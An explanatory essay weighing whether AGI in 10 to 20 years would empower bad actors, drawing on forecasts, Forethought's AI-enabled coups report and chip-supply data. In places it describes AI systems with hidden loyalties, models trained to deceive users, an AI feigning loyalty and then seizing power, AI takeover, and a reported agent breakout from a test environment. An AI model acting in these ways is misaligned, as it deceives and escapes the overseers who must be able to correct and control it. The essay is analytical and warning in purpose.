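# Would AGI in 10 to 20 years put powerful AI in the hands of bad actors?

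## The argument and what it assumes

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled humans. Several companies are trying to build it, and published estimates of when they will succeed range from 2027 to 2050 and beyond. Such an estimate is usually called a timeline. A full timeline assigns probabilities to different years, but people often quote only the median, the year by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that AGI will exist.

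Some people care when AGI arrives because the date affects who would control it. They distrust the current heads of AI companies or current governments, or expect terrorists and criminals to get hold of the systems, so they hope AGI proves harder to build than its developers expect. Others think worse people would control it if it were delayed. Still others think it matters little who has AGI, because nobody would be able to control it.

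AGI in 10 to 20 years, counting from late 2026, would arrive between about 2036 and 2046. An early arrival means AGI by about 2031, and a late one means AGI more than 30 years from now.

### The premises

The argument about bad actors has no standard version and appears mostly in short remarks in pieces about other subjects. Scott Alexander gives it one sentence in *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten that presented a scenario of very fast AI progress. He writes that if developers manage to make the AI do what they intend, power passes by default to a double-digit number of technology oligarchs and members of the US executive branch. He calls the result technofeudalism, and adds that the group would be too divided to be crushingly dictatorial. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter on *Broad Timelines*, an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, lists "short timelines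 are riskier" among several reasons to concentrate on early dates. The full argument runs as follows.

1. AGI arrives by a given date.
2. The people who would hold it at that date would use it to do grave harm or to seize power.
3. The AI does what its holders want.
4. At a different date the holders would be better people, or laws, rivals and defences would restrain them more.
5. So the given date is the more dangerous of the two.

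The claim about who would hold AGI is a forecast, and Ord argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that such forecasts get harder the further away AGI is. If AI transforms the world in 2028, he expects much the same US president, leading companies and main technologies as today. By 2035, two presidential terms will have ended, and a burst investment bubble may have removed today's leading companies. Someone who fears AGI in 2028 can point to particular people, but for 2040 they have to argue from general tendencies, such as the kind of person who rises to the top of large companies and states.

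Whether a bad actor with powerful AI would do grave harm is also open to dispute. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Alexander suggests that things would probably go fine in most cases even after a successful coup, because a perfectly secure dictator in a world of plenty would have no reason for brutality except sadism, and most people are not that sadistic. This assumes that dictators are cruel mainly because they are insecure, and it gives little weight to self-government. But he also counts AI aligned to "a regime with abhorrent values" among the ways humanity could permanently lose its potential.

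The argument assumes that the AI does what its holders want. Making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend is called alignment, and different holders need different amounts of it. A terrorist needs a system that follows instructions through a single project, while a would-be dictator needs one that stays obedient for years, even after it has become far more capable than he is. If alignment fails badly enough, the outcome is an AI takeover, in which systems with goals of their own remove humans from control. It then matters little whether the nominal holder was a bad actor. Paul Christiano, who co-invented a standard method of training chatbots, puts the chance of a takeover at roughly 50% if people build AI as fast as they can, in the lectures collected as Christiano (2026), *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*.

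The harm that a bad actor does with an obedient AI system is usually called misuse, but the technical definition of misuse is narrower than the argument requires. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), defines misuse as a user intentionally instructing an AI system to cause harm, against the developer's intent. It defines misalignment as harm that the system knowingly causes against the developer's intent. Neither definition covers a developer who orders the harm, and many people who make the argument fear that developer most. For their purposes, misuse has to mean any harm that anyone directs an AI system to cause. The paper also describes structural risks, which are harms that arise from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems, with no single one at fault. The argument does not cover these risks,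 because they do not require a bad actor.

The argument therefore compares two dates for AGI only by the danger from whoever would hold it. A date that is safer in that respect could still be worse in others.

### Five kinds of bad actor

In this debate, a bad actor is a person, group or state that would use powerful AI to do grave harm or seize power unlawfully. The term covers at least five kinds of actor, which differ in what they want and what they lack today.

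Lone attackers and terrorists want destruction, for a cause or for its own sake. Most of them lack expertise and helpers, and a capable AI could supply both, for example to someone trying to make a biological weapon. Criminals want money, so they would use AI for theft, fraud and extortion. They might do great damage in total, but they gain nothing by destroying the society they steal from. The hacker in the Google DeepMind paper's standard example, who gets an AI system's help to attack critical infrastructure, could belong to either group.

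Authoritarian states already command police, armies and laboratories. AI would let them watch and coerce more people with fewer officials, and could give them a military advantage abroad. These states do not have to build it first. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues argue in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that if an AI system able to replace human AI researchers comes soon, China will probably be able to steal the recipe for training it, and perhaps the trained model itself.

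The heads of AI companies would have the most capable systems before anyone else, but they have no army and no legal authority over the public. Elected leaders who escape legal limits have both, but they depend on soldiers, officials and judges who may refuse an unlawful order. An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure of power in which AI does the work that used to require the cooperation of such people. It could start in a company, a government, or a faction within one.

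Alexander finds the corporate version hard to believe. A chief executive who wanted to make an AI system secretly loyal to himself would need help from several people on the team that trains its values, and from security staff whose job is to notice unauthorised changes. He compares this to a hospital director getting doctors to kill his political enemies through deliberate medical errors. He worries more about the governmental version, although he expects the American public to have many chances to discover and stop it. His objection weakens as AI takes over the work of the staff who would have to join the conspiracy, so it is strongest for the earliest systems.

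### Many hands or few

Harm can arise in two ways. In the first, many people gain dangerous tools. No single user becomes powerful, but among millions of users a few want to kill, and the danger grows with the number who have access. In the second, a few people gain overwhelming power. In the extreme case, one state or group gains a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough to dominate all the others.

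Reducing the danger from attackers can increase the danger from whoever controls AGI, and vice versa. Shah and colleagues propose keeping dangerous capabilities from attackers by monitoring use, securing the trained model against theft and restricting it to vetted users. These measures all leave control with the company that runs the model or the government that does the vetting. Publishing the model for anyone to download would end that exclusive control, but it would also give the model to attackers. The claim that AGI would fall into "the wrong hands" is therefore useful for policy only if it is clear which danger is meant.

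The two kinds of bad actor would also get access at different times. A forecast for AGI normally gives the year in which some company first has such a system. A company head or a president could exploit it from then on, but a lone attacker would have to wait until it goes on general sale, leaks, or has a cheap imitation. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz distinguishes several events that people mean by "timeline", including the first system with a given ability, its first effects on the physical world, and the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. These events may be years apart. Alexander thinks there is about a 50% chance that more than ten years will pass between an AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and an AI that actually does half of them.

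How concentrated power becomes depends heavily on takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord explains that while progress is steady, a laboratory that starts one year behind stays about one year behind. If AI begins to speed up AI research and progress accelerates sharply, the first laboratory to reach that stage could soon be many years ahead, measured by the earlier pace of progress, even though its rivals are still only about a year behind in time. A fast takeoff in 2040 could therefore concentrate power more than a slow one in 2029. People who treat the date as the main variable are also making an assumption about takeoff.

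### What "10 to 20 years" is being compared with

A forecast of AGI in 10 to 20 years used to be alarming. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, describes the change in *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* (2025). Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, people with short timelines argued that very advanced AI might come within 10 or 20 years, so work on safety, security and international agreement should begin at once. People with long timelines replied that nothing suggested such systems would arrive within 30 years. By 2025, in her account, both industry leaders and traditional sceptics gave figures between three and 20 years. Ord (2026) also reports that staunch proponents of long timelines now expect human-level AI in 10 or 20 years. He cites a chart showing that the average forecast on Metaculus, a public prediction site, fell from about 50 years to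 about five within a five-year span.

Not everyone has come to expect AGI sooner. When Toner's opening pages were posted on the Effective Altruism Forum as *First post of @Helen Toner (of OpenAI board crisis fame)'s new Substack*, a commenter objected that timelines had shortened among people in technology circles. Two months earlier, a room of computational physicists had laughed when someone asked whether AI could soon do their jobs.

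Older remarks about AGI in 10 to 20 years therefore need to be read with their date in mind. In 2016 the phrase meant 2026 to 2036, and the implied alternative was AGI much later or never. In late 2026 it means 2036 to 2046, and the implied alternative is usually AGI before 2031. Someone could have called the prospect frightening in 2016 and call it reassuring now without changing their mind about who can be trusted with power.

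Which facts matter depends on whether AGI arriving between 2036 and 2046 is compared with an earlier or a later arrival. The claim that this period is more dangerous than the next five years requires its company heads, presidents and attackers to be worse, or less restrained. The claim that it is more dangerous than a later period requires another generation of laws, institutions and technical defences to make a real difference. Both claims could be false, or both could be true, in which case the middle period would be the worst of the three. People who hope that AI proves harder to build are in effect betting that 2036 to 2046 would be safer than the next five years, since a moderate delay to an AGI that would otherwise come in 2029 would move it into that period.

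If AGI arrives later, the bad actors to worry about may also change, from chief executives to heads of state. Ord expects that the longer AGI takes, the more likely national or international projects are to replace companies at the frontier.

### Current forecasts

Current forecasts disagree about what AGI is as well as when it will arrive. OpenAI describes it as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to Hastings-Woodhouse's *Why there's so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI*. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, requires AGI to have the full range of human cognitive abilities and in October 2026 expected it within two to three years, according to Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026). The investor Nathan Benaich's annual *State of AI Report* predicted AGI in 2027 without defining it. Lee (2026), in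 *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean comparison of forecasts, criticises this omission because nobody will be able to score the prediction.

Ord prefers to forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world on the scale of an industrial revolution or could take it over if misaligned. Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, which published the AI 2027 scenario, forecast several milestones, and the table gives the one closest to AGI. The table's prediction-market figure combines Metaculus and a similar site, Manifold, and comes from the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025).

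| Forecaster and date | What is to arrive | Forecast | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 | Lifland and colleagues |
| Metaculus and Manifold, December 2025 | AGI; an aggregate with no single definition | 50% by 2030 | AI Futures Project |
| Ord, 2026 | AI able to take over the world if misaligned, and doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress | Median 2038; 80% interval from 3 to 100 years | Forethought |
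| AI Impacts survey of AI researchers, 2023 | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Median 2047 | Hastings-Woodhouse |
| Forecasting Research Institute expert panel, April–May 2026 | AI that beats top-10% experts at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times the human cost | Median 2050, if AGI comes before 2100 | Lee |

Only Ord's median falls between 2036 and 2046. The panel's median of 2050 is conditional on AGI arriving this century, so its unconditional median would be later. The survey figure depends heavily on wording. With a different definition, the same researchers' figure in 2023 was 2116.

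Kokotajlo's forecasts have moved in both directions. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* records that his median year for AGI was 2027 from 2022 onwards, 2028 by April 2025 and 2030 by that November. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little change in August 2026. Less than three months later, the whole team thought that an AI able to replace all of a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. Their main new evidence was an estimate by METR, which tests AI systems, that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate. Mowshowitz agrees that the forecast should move earlier but puts the chance of such an AI arriving in 2027 below one half.

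The later medians deserve somewhat less weight. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters, people with unusually good records at prediction, had greatly underestimated the pace of progress, and AI experts had somewhat underestimated it. The earliest dates are also open to question because they rely on benchmarks and companies' internal measurements. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares these forecasts with data from OpenAI and Google on real work inside those companies, and finds that AI handles far shorter tasks there than the forecasts imply.

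Because AGI could arrive earlier or later than expected, the range of a forecast is as informative as its median. Ord gives transformative AI about a 20% chance of arriving within five years, a 30% chance of arriving between then and 2038, and a 50% chance of arriving later or never. Alexander, who defines AGI as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, puts the chance at 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. His numbers make arrival between 2034 and 2045 about as likely as arrival after 2045, and half as likely as arrival before 2034.

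## The case that an early arrival empowers the wrong people

If AGI arrives by about 2031, one of a few American companies will probably build it, under executives and a federal government much like today's. Some people find that alarming whether or not they expect kinder leaders after 2036. They argue that whoever gets AGI first could pull far ahead of everyone else within months, and that the laws, audits and military rules that would restrain such a group do not exist yet.

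### The company heads

Some of the first people to voice this fear were running an AI company. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. By the summer of 2017, its founders had decided that building AGI would take billions of dollars and that they needed a for-profit company to raise the money. Elon Musk, one of the founders, wanted most of the shares and wanted to be chief executive. He told the others he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", though he expected that control to shrink quickly as the board grew.

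On 20 September 2017 two other founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, objected in an email to Musk and Sam Altman. OpenAI (2024) later published the email in a blog post, *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. Sutskever and Brockman wrote that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind could create such a dictatorship, but thought it a bad idea to respond with a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose. They also asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him and how AGI connected to his political goals. Musk replied within ten minutes that discussions were over, and he left the following February.

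One argument in the email does not depend on anyone's character. Musk had said that the founders' greatest power was their ability to leave. But resigning in protest works only while a project needs the person who resigns, and Sutskever and Brockman replied that the company would matter far more than any individual once it was on track to AGI.

OpenAI published the exchange in December 2024, while Musk was suing it. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* describes the post as meant to show OpenAI's side of the story, so the selection may favour the company. But the emails are still good evidence of what the founders feared, because they date from 2017 and include unflattering doubts about Altman, who now heads the company.

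In July 2017 Sutskever thought that AGI might be possible within six to eight years. Nine years later Altman still runs OpenAI, Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, and Musk has a competing company, xAI. This continuity supports the prediction that an early AGI would go to people we can already name. It is less encouraging for anyone who hopes that a delay would bring in new people, because a ten-year delay starting in 2017 would be nearly over and these three still lead AI companies.

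Internal checks on company heads have a poor record. OpenAI's board removed Altman in 2023, but he was back within days. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) reports that several witnesses at the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit described concerns about Altman's truthfulness, including Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two former members of that board. The jury found in May that Musk had sued too late, so it never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the newspaper that the trial was a reminder of how much the future of AI depends on a very small group of people and their rivalries.

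### The government over them

The federal government could restrict these companies or take control of their systems, so it also matters who is president when AGI arrives. Donald Trump's second term runs until January 2029. Al-Sibai reported in *AI Bros Terrified Singularity Will Hit While Trump Is President* that Steven Heidel, an OpenAI employee, wrote after the 2024 election that "by many estimates" Trump would be the AGI president. On a Reddit forum about advanced AI, one user called the combination of Trump and AGI apocalyptic, and another would have preferred an AGI that nobody controlled. A few anonymous posts cannot show how common this fear was, but it concerned Trump's term specifically and would no longer apply if AGI came after January 2029.

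Soon after the election, Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, took the opposite view in Hyperdimensional's *AI Safety Under Republican Leadership*. He argued that the Biden administration had attached so many other aims to AI policy, from racial bias to the environment, that it could not concentrate on the most serious risks. Federal guidance on AI risk, for example, advised developers to consult trade associations, environmental groups and many others before releasing a system. He thought this approach had also turned many Republicans against AI safety. A Republican administration, he argued, could instead hire good technical staff and work closely with the leading companies on a few major dangers. Ball called this an opportunity and said nothing in the essay was a prediction.

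Two years later, the opportunity looks largely unused. *The Few Dominating AI Could Wield Insane Concentration Of Power, Researcher Warns* (Burg and Jekielek, 2026) reports that Trump has played down the risks and favours self-regulation by the industry. It was written after a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ball did not ask for strict regulation in 2024, because he considered catastrophic risks still mostly theoretical, so the lack of new law does not by itself prove him wrong. But his argument concerns how well an administration would study and reduce the technology's dangers, and does not address whether a president would abuse it. Close partnerships between the White House and AI companies could help with those dangers and still make abuse easier.

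nonplus (2026), in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, a post first published in Forethought's newsletter, treats such a partnership as one of the two most likely routes to rule by a tiny group. The other is an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI. The pseudonymous writer puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%, assuming that developers solve alignment and that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field, arrives this century. Heads of government figure in most of that risk. Routes that involve only a company leader add up to about 8%, mainly because a government can see a company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. These figures rest largely on gut estimates, as the writer admits, but the reasoning is sound as long as the government keeps track of what its companies can do.

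### Replacing the people a coup needs

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, gives the fullest account of how AI could replace a coup's human supporters. The paper considers AI that surpasses the best human experts at the work a coup requires, such as weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and that can also control robots able to replace soldiers. Many definitions of AGI require less than this, so such a coup might become possible only some time after AGI arrives.

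Part of the danger is the amount of work a single AI project could do. Forethought estimates that if AI becomes as efficient as the human brain, one project could run the equivalent of 5 million to 50 billion human workers by around 2030. The range is wide because the underlying estimates of the brain's computing power differ by a factor of 10,000. About 20 million people work in research and development worldwide, so the low figure is a quarter of that workforce and the high figure is 2,500 times as large.

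The researchers describe three mechanisms: AI workforces that openly obey one leader, AI systems with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to the strongest AI.

AI systems could end up openly obeying one leader without anyone planning a coup. In one of their scenarios, an army replaces soldiers with AI-controlled robots during a confrontation with a rival power. The head of state insists that the robots obey him, which sounds reasonable for a commander-in-chief. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and his orders, but in the rush nobody decides which takes priority if they conflict. Later he gives an unlawful order, and in some circumstances the robots carry it out.

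Human officials have sometimes refused such orders. In 1973 the US attorney general and his deputy resigned rather than obey President Nixon's order to fire the prosecutor investigating him. A third official complied, but the resignations helped set off a public outcry. An obedient AI system would have carried out the first order, with no resignation to alert the public.

Forethought does not expect AI to be loyal to leaders by default, because systems in the army and the civil service would face a lot of scrutiny, but it expects that scrutiny to weaken in a war or an emergency. Lawful behaviour is also hard to specify. In a constitutional crisis, authorities disagree about what the law requires, and a leader could feed an AI system false information about recent events.

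Hidden loyalties would start inside an AI company. A chief executive would replace most of the human researchers with AI systems that follow his instructions, then order those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation would train its successors in the same way, without any human taking part or needing to know. Eventually the government and the army would buy the company's systems, which would behave lawfully in every test and act for him when he needed them. These systems would pursue his interests flexibly, as a human spy does, whereas a backdoor is a planted flaw that makes a model misbehave only on a few preset inputs.

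When the Forethought report appeared in April 2025, researchers had already trained AI systems to deceive users about their intentions. That deception was crude and easy to discover, and it required a lot of technical work by people who might reveal it. Detection may improve as fast as concealment, but outside auditors would still be at a disadvantage if a company had much stronger AI than they did or withheld its training data.

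Exclusive access could develop because only a few organisations can afford to build the most capable systems, and rising costs may leave even fewer. A fast takeoff could then put the leading project far ahead of the rest, or a government might merge the projects into one for national security. A chief executive or a few officials could then reserve the leading project's best system for themselves, again citing security. They could use it to design weapons, break into military computers or plan a political campaign, and nobody outside the group would have equally good advice. Exclusive access also makes the other two mechanisms easier, since the same AI could help a leader get obedient systems into the army or hide loyalties from auditors.

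The consequences could last much longer than those of an ordinary coup. A dictator today has to keep his generals and ministers content, but one with an AI workforce could replace even his closest allies. If the coup took place in the country that leads the world in AI, he might then dominate other countries too. But Forethought notes that an AI system that only pretended to be loyal might help with the coup and then take power itself.

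### A president against the legislature

In one of the report's scenarios, a government takes over all advanced AI development on national security grounds. It restricts the most dangerous abilities, but a small group of senior officials, including the president, keeps sole access to the best hacking tools. Meanwhile, the army replaces more and more of its soldiers with AI-controlled robots. When the legislature opposes the president, he hacks a wide range of military systems at once. He disables some, uses the rest to impose martial law, and dissolves the legislature.

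Today a president who tried this would need the help of four groups of people, any of which could refuse.

| What the president needs | Who could refuse today | What AI changes |
|---|---|---|
| A way into the military's computer systems | Government hackers, who could decline, resign or alert the press | AI does the hacking for the few officials with access |
| Forces to impose martial law | Officers and soldiers, who could disobey | He uses robots that he has hacked |
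| No resistance from the rest of the army | Commanders, who could send loyal units against him | The same attack disables their machines |
| A working state and economy afterwards | Civil servants, and workers who could strike | AI systems do their jobs |

A coup leader would not need the whole army. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and some succeeded with only a few battalions because the plotters kept other forces from intervening. Few took place in stable democracies, though, so they are weak evidence of how the United States would respond to one.

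The simultaneous hack is the most doubtful step because it requires an army that has already fielded many robots with the same weaknesses. That could happen if one AI project designed most of them in a hurry and reused its software. An army would be much harder to capture if it bought from several independent developers, fitted its robots with off-switches the AI couldn't control, and kept large human units.

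### What an early date makes easier

An early arrival matters most because it leaves less time to put rules in place. Forethought recommends training AI systems to refuse help with coups, auditing them for hidden loyalties, and dividing command over military AI so that nobody controls enough of it to seize power. It also calls for security that would stop even an AI company's chief executive from tampering with a model. These measures have to be in place before AI can give serious help with a coup, and in 2025 the three researchers judged existing protections far too weak. Federal law had still not caught up by late 2026. CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill in September to ban superintelligence. Common Dreams' later *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports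 that Representative Yassamin Ansari was still urging Congress to rein in the leading AI companies and said that it could not wait until 2027. If AGI came in 2029, Congress would have about two years to pass a law and build an agency able to enforce it.

Whether anyone gets exclusive access depends mainly on how fast takeoff is, and it could be fast at any date. But an early arrival would be some evidence of a fast takeoff. Very early forecasts, such as those from Daniel Kokotajlo's group, rely heavily on AI speeding up AI research. If they prove right, it will probably be because this feedback loop is strong, which would also make takeoff fast.

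The date has little effect on some of the other steps. Leaders will want obedient subordinates in 2040 as much as in 2029, and armies will still fear falling behind. Waiting also doesn't settle whom an AI system should obey when a president and a court disagree, unless someone uses the time to decide.

An early arrival would make two of the routes harder. If AGI came in 2029, most soldiers, police officers and civil servants would still be human, so a president would find few robots to command or hack. Forethought itself says that robots able to do all human work still need significant technical progress, and factories would then have to build them in large numbers. By 2040 an army might have spent ten years replacing its soldiers with robots. A very fast takeoff could shrink this difference, because AI might design the robots and run the factories. In one scenario, a company has built a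 vast industry of factories and robots, and its chief executive orders them to produce an army of tiny drones when the government tries to break the company up.

A head of government could also greatly expand his power without robots. In another scenario, he puts all advanced AI development under a new agency and keeps the strongest system for himself. He uses it to plan campaigns that win his party landslide victories, watch the population, prosecute opponents selectively, and stage a cyber attack that investigators blame on a foreign power. The attack lets him claim emergency powers, and he eventually dissolves the legislature without effective opposition. This route needs only an existing office and exclusive access to very capable AI, so an early arrival helps it most. The case for fearing an early arrival is therefore stronger for heads of government than for company heads, who would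 need either a robot army or years of hidden preparation.

### Kokotajlo's warnings

Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, made the best-known recent statement of this fear. In a post on 8 September 2026, quoted by CBS News, he wrote that AI companies cannot control even their current systems. If they did manage to control superintelligence, he wrote, they would have created "the most intense concentration of power in human history", because the systems would obey a tiny handful of people. In an interview broadcast on 24 September, reported by Burg and Jekielek, he said that whoever controlled an army of superintelligences could control the country "one way or another".

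Kokotajlo thus expects power to become concentrated if the technical work succeeds. He puts the chance of a catastrophe such as human extinction at about 70% on the present course, according to Sözcü's *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı*, a Turkish account of another interview. In the September interview, he wanted the companies to slow down to allow time to find "a more sophisticated solution". He is relying on better rules and methods, so his argument would hold even if the company heads of 2040 were no more trustworthy than today's.

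In the interview that Sözcü describes, Kokotajlo says that Altman, Musk and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, each fear that a rival who reached AGI first could become a dictator. Musk had a similar fear about Hassabis in 2017. A company head who thinks this way has a reason to hurry, because he trusts himself more than his competitors. Fear of AGI falling into the wrong hands can therefore speed up its arrival, even though in public the same fear is an argument for delay.

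Some experts disagree with Kokotajlo and doubt that any of this is near. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told CBS News that today's systems are nowhere near the general capabilities of humans, and Darrell West of the Brookings Institution expects AI to need years, if not decades, to match the full range of human skills. Neither is quoted as disputing what would follow if a few people controlled superintelligence.

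### Who decides who gets access

A small version of the access problem has already arisen. In 2026 Anthropic decided that its model Claude Mythos Preview was too dangerous to release to the public. The UK's AI Security Institute had found that the model could carry out multi-stage cyber attacks and could find and exploit software flaws by itself. Anthropic let a few outside customers use it, and later extended access to partners in Project Glasswing, including Apple, Google, Amazon's cloud business and JPMorgan Chase. The partners were to use it to find and repair flaws before attackers had similar tools.

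This kept a powerful hacking tool away from most criminals and terrorists. It also meant that Anthropic alone decided, by its own criteria, who could protect themselves early, because no law or agreed standard existed. A bank or foreign government left off the list had to wait.

Forethought would approve of part of this. It recommends that developers share hacking abilities with the people who secure critical systems before releasing them more widely. It strongly advises against leaving a dangerous ability with a single actor, but it does not want such abilities published either. It prefers that developers share the ability with several trusted parties, such as auditors, government safety institutes and members of both the executive and the legislature, and that more than one of them monitor how everyone uses it. Project Glasswing spread access among several large companies, but Anthropic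 chose which ones.

A public body with legal authority could take over that choice, and there would be more time to create one if AGI arrived after 2036. If AGI arrived by 2031, the White House would be the most likely alternative to the company. The decision would no longer be private, but one person would command both the armed forces and the strongest hacking tools, which is how the scenario of the president and the legislature begins.

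## The case that a later arrival empowers worse people

Some people who fear bad actors still hope AGI comes soon. The companies closest to building it are few and mostly American, and a delay would give dictatorships and less careful developers time to catch up. The years before AGI also carry other dangers, such as war. On this view, AGI between 2036 and 2046 would be more dangerous than AGI by 2031.

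### China's chips

Training and running the most capable AI systems takes very large numbers of advanced chips. The United States has restricted sales of these chips to China since 2022, and Chinese chipmakers cannot get the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest circuits. These export controls hurt most at the start, when China has no good substitutes. Over time they also give Chinese chipmakers a protected home market, which pays for better factories and gives programmers a reason to adapt their software to Chinese chips.

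Toby Ord warns in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that by 2035 China will have had 13 years to build up its own chip industry and may have moved ahead. He writes that the White House considered this danger when it drafted its chip export controls, but officials were thinking about shorter timelines. By 2035 China may also have invaded Taiwan, which would cut the West off from its largest source of chips.

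China has already begun shifting to domestic chips. *Глава Huawei*, a Russian report from ServerNews, describes how Beijing started pushing companies towards them in 2025, after Washington blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip. The Trump administration allowed sales of the stronger H200 at the end of that year, but H200 deliveries to China brought in less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in a recent quarter. Eric Xu, who heads Huawei, admits that its Ascend chips are slower than imported ones, but promotes them as a supply that no foreign government can cut off.

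Xu also claims that Ascend now outsells Nvidia in China, though the Vietnamese report *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc*, from Kiến Thức, notes that nobody has verified this independently. Báo Hà Tĩnh's *Huawei xuất xưởng hơn 100 triệu chip Kirin* gives shipment figures that suggest otherwise. In the first half of 2026, Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips, up from 300,000 a year earlier, while Nvidia shipped 678,000 in China. The newspaper does not say who counted them, so neither claim is certain, but both put Huawei close to Nvidia in the number of chips sold in China.

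Huawei is much further behind in computing power. *Huawei становится китайской Nvidia* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT, compares Huawei's and Nvidia's chips by how many calculations they can do per second in FP8, a low-precision number format common in AI. Huawei's Ascend 960DT, due in early 2027, should do 2 quadrillion, compared with 4.5 quadrillion for Nvidia's existing B200. The Ascend 980, due in 2029, should do 7.2 quadrillion, compared with 17.5 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin. Huawei's chips should move data to and from memory faster, but this mainly helps with running finished models. Even if all 572,000 chips that Huawei shipped had been as fast as the 960DT, they would have matched the computing power of only about 254,000 B200s.

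Huawei cannot make enough chips either. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that the company has brought the training version of the Ascend 960 forward by nine months but admits that supply falls short of demand. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek runs models on Ascend chips but still trains its large ones on Nvidia's. China made 53 billion integrated circuits in July 2026, according to Global Times' *Huawei’s Kirin 9050 series has been mass-produced* (2026), but that total includes chips of every kind, so it is a poor measure of the country's position in AI.

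If AGI came in 2029, China would probably still be short of computing power. Huawei's published plans are little guide to 2040. By 2031 the company hopes to pack transistors as densely as a 1.4-nanometre process would, which is very ambitious without EUV machines. But even rough equality with the United States would be enough to put a one-party state among the first holders of AGI.

An early American lead could also be smaller than the chip figures suggest. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that AI companies cannot currently stop a determined state from stealing their models. People generally put these companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five can withstand the best-resourced state attackers. A thief short of chips could not run as many copies of a stolen model as its owner, so export controls would keep some of their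 value after a theft.

### Cheaper training

A delay could also let many smaller actors in. Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same level of ability with less computing. Suppose that the computing needed for a given ability falls threefold every year and the price of computing stays the same. A training run that costs $1 billion today would then cost, after ten years,

$1,000,000,000 ÷ 3¹⁰ = $1,000,000,000 ÷ 59,049 ≈ $17,000.

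The result depends heavily on the rate. If the requirement only halved each year, the run would cost about $980,000 after ten years, and if it fell fourfold each year, the run would cost less than $1,000. Nobody knows whether any of these rates would last a decade. But even at the slowest of the three, a small business or a terrorist group could afford a run that only a giant company can afford today.

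This calculation gives the price of an ability that somebody has already achieved, so it is a poor guide to who will build AGI first. Suppose that AGI would cost $1 billion to train in 2029. Several companies could pay that, so one of them would probably build it then. AGI would first arrive in 2039 at a cost of $17,000 only if everyone who could afford it earlier held back for ten years. If AGI comes late because it is hard to build, the best-funded developers will probably still build it first, and it may take as much as they can afford to spend, which few others could match whatever the date.

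Falling costs are therefore a stronger objection to a deliberate halt than to a natural delay. During a halt, the leading companies would stop at an agreed limit while everyone else approached it. Enforcing the halt would also become harder. Frontier training now requires huge data centres that are difficult to hide, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect better algorithms, better chips and training spread over many sites to eventually make such centres unnecessary.

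Someone who trained AGI for $17,000 would still lack the data centres to run millions of copies. Fewer copies could be enough for a terrorist who wants a weapon designed, but someone who wanted to rule a country would need far more computing power. Cheap training therefore mainly adds to the danger from many people having AGI.

### Risks that build up every year

A long wait for AGI also leaves more time for catastrophes unrelated to it, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes state risks, which grow with the time people spend in a dangerous situation, from transition risks, which come with a particular step however long people wait to take it. The risk of war is a state risk, and the risk from creating AGI is a transition risk.

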